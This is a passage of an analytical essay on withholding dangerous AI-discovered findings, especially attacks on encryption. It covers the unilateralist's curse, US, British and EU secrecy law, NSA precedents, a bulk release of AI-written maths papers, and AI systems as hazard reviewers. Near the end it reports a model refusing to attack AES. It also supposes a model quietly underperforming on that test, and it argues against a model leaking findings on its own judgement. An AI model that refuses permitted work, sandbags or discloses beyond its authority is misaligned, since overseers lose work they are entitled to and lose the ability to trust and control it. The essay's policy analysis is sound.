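Withholding a finding works only while everyone who has it keeps it secret. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. If all of them want what is best for everyone and each relies on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should.

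Suppose five laboratories independently reach a finding that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. With ten laboratories, it is about 89%. This can happen even if no laboratory is reckless, because publication depends on the most optimistic one. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), a reply to the later journal version of the paper, starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may well be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

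As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people give up some of their freedom to act on their own judgement. They describe three ways to apply it. The holders can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk to each other, each can demand stronger evidence before acting, because acting alone makes a difference only when everyone else has decided against it. In the example, each laboratory would have to reduce its chance of error from 20% to about 4.4% to bring the group's chance down to 20%. Or the holders can follow a group rule, such as a majority vote, even when they still disagree with the result. The finding would then come out only if at least three of the five laboratories were wrong, which has a chance of about 6%.

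All this is easier if the holders know about each other, but two companies that have found the same secret attack have good reasons not to say so. An agency that receives confidential reports from both, as the US government did from Anthropic and OpenAI, can tell one holder that another exists. This may be the most useful thing a government can do without a new law.

The figures also assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all five asked the same AI model whether the finding was safe, they might all make the same mistake. The chance of publication would then stay near 20% however many laboratories there were, but a majority vote would no longer reduce it to 6%.

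By the same arithmetic, a group will be too cautious when any member can block a release. If a useful finding needs approval from five reviewers, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is 67%. Adding reviewers raises that chance, just as adding people who can each publish alone makes publication more likely. The US advisory board approved Fouchier's bird flu paper by 12 votes to 6, but would have recommended against publication if approval had required a unanimous vote.

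*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. People who ignored the majority have caused a good deal of what we now count as progress. This is a serious objection to deferring as a general habit, but a weaker one for actions that nobody can undo. Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralists curse* includes the introduction of rabbits to Australia among its examples, and publishing a weapon design is similarly irreversible. A holder who withholds too much can usually correct the mistake later, with some loss, but one who publishes too much can't. That asymmetry seems a good enough reason to defer on the few findings that could do very great harm and to leave people free with the rest.

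### What American law can reach

A government could solve the problem of the lone publisher by making publication illegal, but American courts make this difficult. They call an order that forbids publication in advance a "prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

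The strongest statute is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such data is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produced it and whether or not an official has marked it, so lawyers call it "born secret". If a private company's model worked out an atomic bomb design from textbooks, the design would apparently be restricted data even if nobody had read it yet.

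The best-known test of the Act came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin banned publication, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later, another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran its article. No higher court decided whether the government can constitutionally treat privately derived ideas as secret from birth. The case also illustrates the unilateralist's curse, because the order bound one publisher while several people were close to working out the same design.

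Other laws are narrower. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, covers only patent applications. It lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. Several thousand orders are in force, and anyone who breaks one can go to prison. But nobody can patent a purely mathematical result, and a federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, so a discovery that a model made alone may never reach the patent office. A company that wants to publish can also avoid an order by not applying for a patent.

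Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work done for it under contract. If a company finds an attack with its own model and money, officials can't classify the attack until the company signs a contract that gives the government ownership or control of it.

Export controls cover technical information as well as goods, but they restrict careful sharing more than publication, which is the opposite of what a hazardous finding requires. The Commerce Department's rules mostly exempt information that anyone can read, along with fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. They do not exempt information that a company means to keep secret. If a method for attacking encryption counts as controlled technology, the company might need a licence to send it to a foreign cryptographer for review, or even to show it to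 some of its own foreign employees. It would generally not need a licence to post the same method on a public website.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws it has found or bought that aren't publicly known. Under rules the White House published in 2017, a board from about ten agencies weighs the benefit of telling the product's maker against the value of keeping the flaw for spying or law enforcement. The rules favour disclosure, and at least once a year the board must reconsider each flaw it keeps. The rules allow exceptions, for example where an agreement with a foreign partner or supplier restricts disclosure.

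The process binds only the government, so a company that reports a flaw to an agency can still publish it. The company risks the agency keeping the flaw secret and using it. The NSA also serves as the process's secretariat. It is unclear whether a weakness in the mathematics of encryption counts as a flaw under the process, or whether the board has considered the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. If such a weakness did count, the annual review would at least set a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

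Apart from nuclear weapons, no American statute clearly allows the government to forbid a private company from publishing a true result that its model found. The government could still ask a court to block publication, as it did with the Pentagon Papers, but it would have to learn of the finding beforehand and persuade a judge that the harm was grave and imminent. The rules on dual-use biology, described earlier, mostly apply to laboratories that take federal money.

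### Britain and the European Union

British law gives the state somewhat more power to withhold findings. Under the Patents Act 1977, the patent office can stop an application from being published if it would endanger national security or public safety, and a toxin might count as a danger to public safety. British courts have also been more willing to ban publication, as they did with *Spycatcher* until the book was so widely available abroad that the bans achieved nothing. A committee of officials and editors issues notices asking newspapers and broadcasters not to publish certain defence information. Compliance is voluntary and fairly common. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, has its own process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, overseen by an independent commissioner. However, the Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication unless the government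 can show that it needs to interfere.

In 2012 the Dutch government used export law to require Fouchier to get a licence before sending the bird flu manuscript to *Science* in the United States. European rules exempt "basic scientific research", but Dutch officials argued that the work had a practical aim. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without settling whether such papers need a licence. A European laboratory that wants to publish a dangerous result may therefore face a legal obstacle that an American one would not, although in this case the requirement only delayed the paper.

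### The NSA and cryptography papers

The nearest precedent for government control of privately discovered mathematics began in 1977, after university researchers started publishing new kinds of encryption, a subject the NSA had previously had almost to itself. In July, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that papers at its coming conference might break export law, which then classed encryption as a munition. The NSA said that Meyer had acted privately. Stanford's lawyers took the threat seriously enough that Martin Hellman, a professor, presented two papers in place of the students who had co-written them. In 1978, the Justice Department advised the White House that using export rules against private cryptography research would be unconstitutional.

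In 1978 the government also used the Invention Secrecy Act to issue secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and to the inventors of a voice scrambler. Both orders became public scandals, and the government withdrew them within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university lawyers, with an NSA representative, considered a law requiring authors to submit papers for review. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary scheme instead. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida dissented, arguing that any such restraint would damage the field and protect little.

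The scheme was voluntary. Some authors took part, and the NSA objected to few papers, but the scheme seems to have faded away during the 1980s as the field grew and more of its work took place outside the United States. By 1989, a request from the NSA could do little to prevent publication. That year, Xerox submitted a paper on encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Someone with a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

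As of December 2026, the US government is considering something similar for AI. The NSA may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit ordinary users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with commercial AI, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026) adds in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the agency might also see findings first.

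A government that can't order a private company to keep a theorem secret could get much the same result by consent if the company's cryptographers all held clearances and did the work under a government contract. People who receive classified information sign agreements that require government review before they publish on related subjects. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former intelligence officer who had published a book without submitting it for review.

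The US government already has considerable informal influence. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked the leading AI companies to pause work that might help break encryption, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had paused, but Constantin, citing Reuters, writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have. The NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and mostly approves, because the NSA is the one agency with the skill to test such models.

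The NSA has relevant expertise, but it also has a conflict of interest because it breaks codes, and outsiders can't challenge a rule they haven't heard of. Company executives and independent experts argue that controls on research would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

The 1980s scheme failed because it depended on many professors who didn't particularly need the NSA's approval. A scheme now might last longer, since only a few companies have the strongest models and all of them want the government's goodwill. But it would cover only those companies, and as Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their joint statement, American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. Merkle's paper also became public even though his employer had cooperated.

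### 722 manuscripts at once

Most of these arrangements assume that findings arrive one at a time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

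OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes computer-checked proofs, rules for revising and citing the papers, and advice from an independent group of mathematicians. It doesn't mention any check for hazards, though OpenAI may have done one privately, and most of the results presumably needed none. But The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that cryptographers were uneasy about the release because of what further progress of this kind might do to encryption.

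The mathematicians had wanted more openness. In September they had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because the companies might leave the rest of the field behind. They had also asked the companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The NSA's request about two months later had some of the same practical effect for the opposite reason. A company can't fully satisfy both the mathematicians and the NSA. Publishing the prompt and the cost is good scientific practice, but if the result is hazardous, it would also tell an adversary how to repeat the search and how much to budget for it.

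Human experts couldn't have studied all this in depth. The Cryptography Incident Review Group had two weeks with the lattice papers. A similar body that spent two weeks on each of the 372 groups of results, one after another, would need more than 14 years. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI-written manuscripts are already arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, and lists dual-use risk first among six problems for governing AI in science.

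Quickly sorting papers by subject would leave far fewer to study, since a theorem about the shapes of surfaces is rarely dangerous. But it would miss some that should be studied, such as the optimisation paper that revealed the main idea behind Google's withheld quantum circuits.

Screening the questions would be easier. OpenAI had a list of about 4,000 problems before the model started, and a few cryptographers could have read it in days and marked the problems whose solutions might weaken encryption. Chen's later instruction to OpenAI's researchers works roughly this way. Screening questions can't catch a dangerous method that turns up in the proof of something harmless, so someone would still have to look at the answers, though they would have fewer dangerous results to find.

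Correcting a paper after release is no substitute for deciding beforehand whether to withhold it. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI keeps every earlier version public so that readers can see what changed, which is the right policy for mistakes. But if one of the papers had contained a working attack, that policy would have kept the attack available, and deleting the paper would not have helped much once people had downloaded it.

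### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system could read 722 manuscripts in an afternoon, so companies will probably use AI for much of this work. A human reviewer will remember a dangerous finding, but an operator can run a copy of a model, record its verdict and delete everything else. This would mostly solve the problem, raised by the chess study, of judging a concept without learning it, provided that the verdict reveals little about the finding.

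The verdict might be wrong, though. Suppose one finding in a thousand is seriously hazardous, and an AI reviewer catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 findings, it would flag about 510, of which nine or ten would be real hazards. These numbers are hypothetical, but similar results are likely wherever hazards are rare. People would still have to check the flagged findings, and because about 98% would be harmless, they could easily stop taking the list seriously. Checking that list would still be much better than reading all 10,000 findings.

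Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Jimenez and colleagues warn that if scientists rely on the same few models and also use AI naively to evaluate proposals, they may reward work for resembling earlier work. A hazard reviewer with that habit would be good at recognising old dangers but not new ones. It might be worst at judging its own discoveries, because it would probably miss the same things when checking them that it failed to understand when making them. A company could use another developer's model as a second reviewer if it were willing to reveal its secrets to a competitor's system.

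A model can also withhold a finding by refusing to look for it. Claude Mythos Preview at first declined to attack AES, but this did little harm because the model gave its reason and a researcher could argue with it. If it had made a poor attempt without saying so, the researchers would have believed that the cipher had passed a test. The new safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI apply to internal models as well as commercial ones, so people who test encryption for a living may encounter such refusals more often.

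Many people would object, with good reason, that an AI system which withholds findings is deciding what people may know. Citizens can vote out a government and staff can argue with a manager, but nobody elected the model, and it loses nothing by being wrong. A widely used model would also apply the same judgement everywhere. If it left out a finding without mentioning it, nobody would know there was a decision to dispute.

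Part of the objection applies to the developer instead. A company trains its model to refuse certain requests, so many refusals are company policy, and people who dislike the policy can at least complain to someone. The objection is strongest when the model reaches a judgement that its developer neither intended nor knows about.

It would be no better to let the model release findings on its own judgement, for instance because it thought its developer was hiding something the public needed. A model can run thousands of times on the same material, and each run could disclose the finding. If each of 1,000 runs independently had a 0.1% chance of telling an outsider, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. A model therefore has to be far more reluctant than a human whistleblower to act alone, even if its judgement is just as good.

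It is probably better for the model to stop, say that it has stopped and why, and leave the decision to a named person. The model can then delay the release of a finding but can't decide whether to withhold it. This also leaves a record that someone can appeal against, which wouldn't exist if the model silently omitted the finding.

That person has to see the finding before anyone else acts on it, and this may get harder. Tomašev, who worked on the chess study, and others at Google DeepMind expect AI agents at different institutions to pass tasks and results to one another and to trade for what they need. A finding could then reach a second institution before anyone at the first had read it. Jimenez and colleagues want agents that can start physical experiments to have explicit limits on what they may do, a record of their actions, and points where a person must approve the next step. An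 agent that can send results outside its institution needs the same controls, because once another institution has a finding, the first can no longer withhold it alone.
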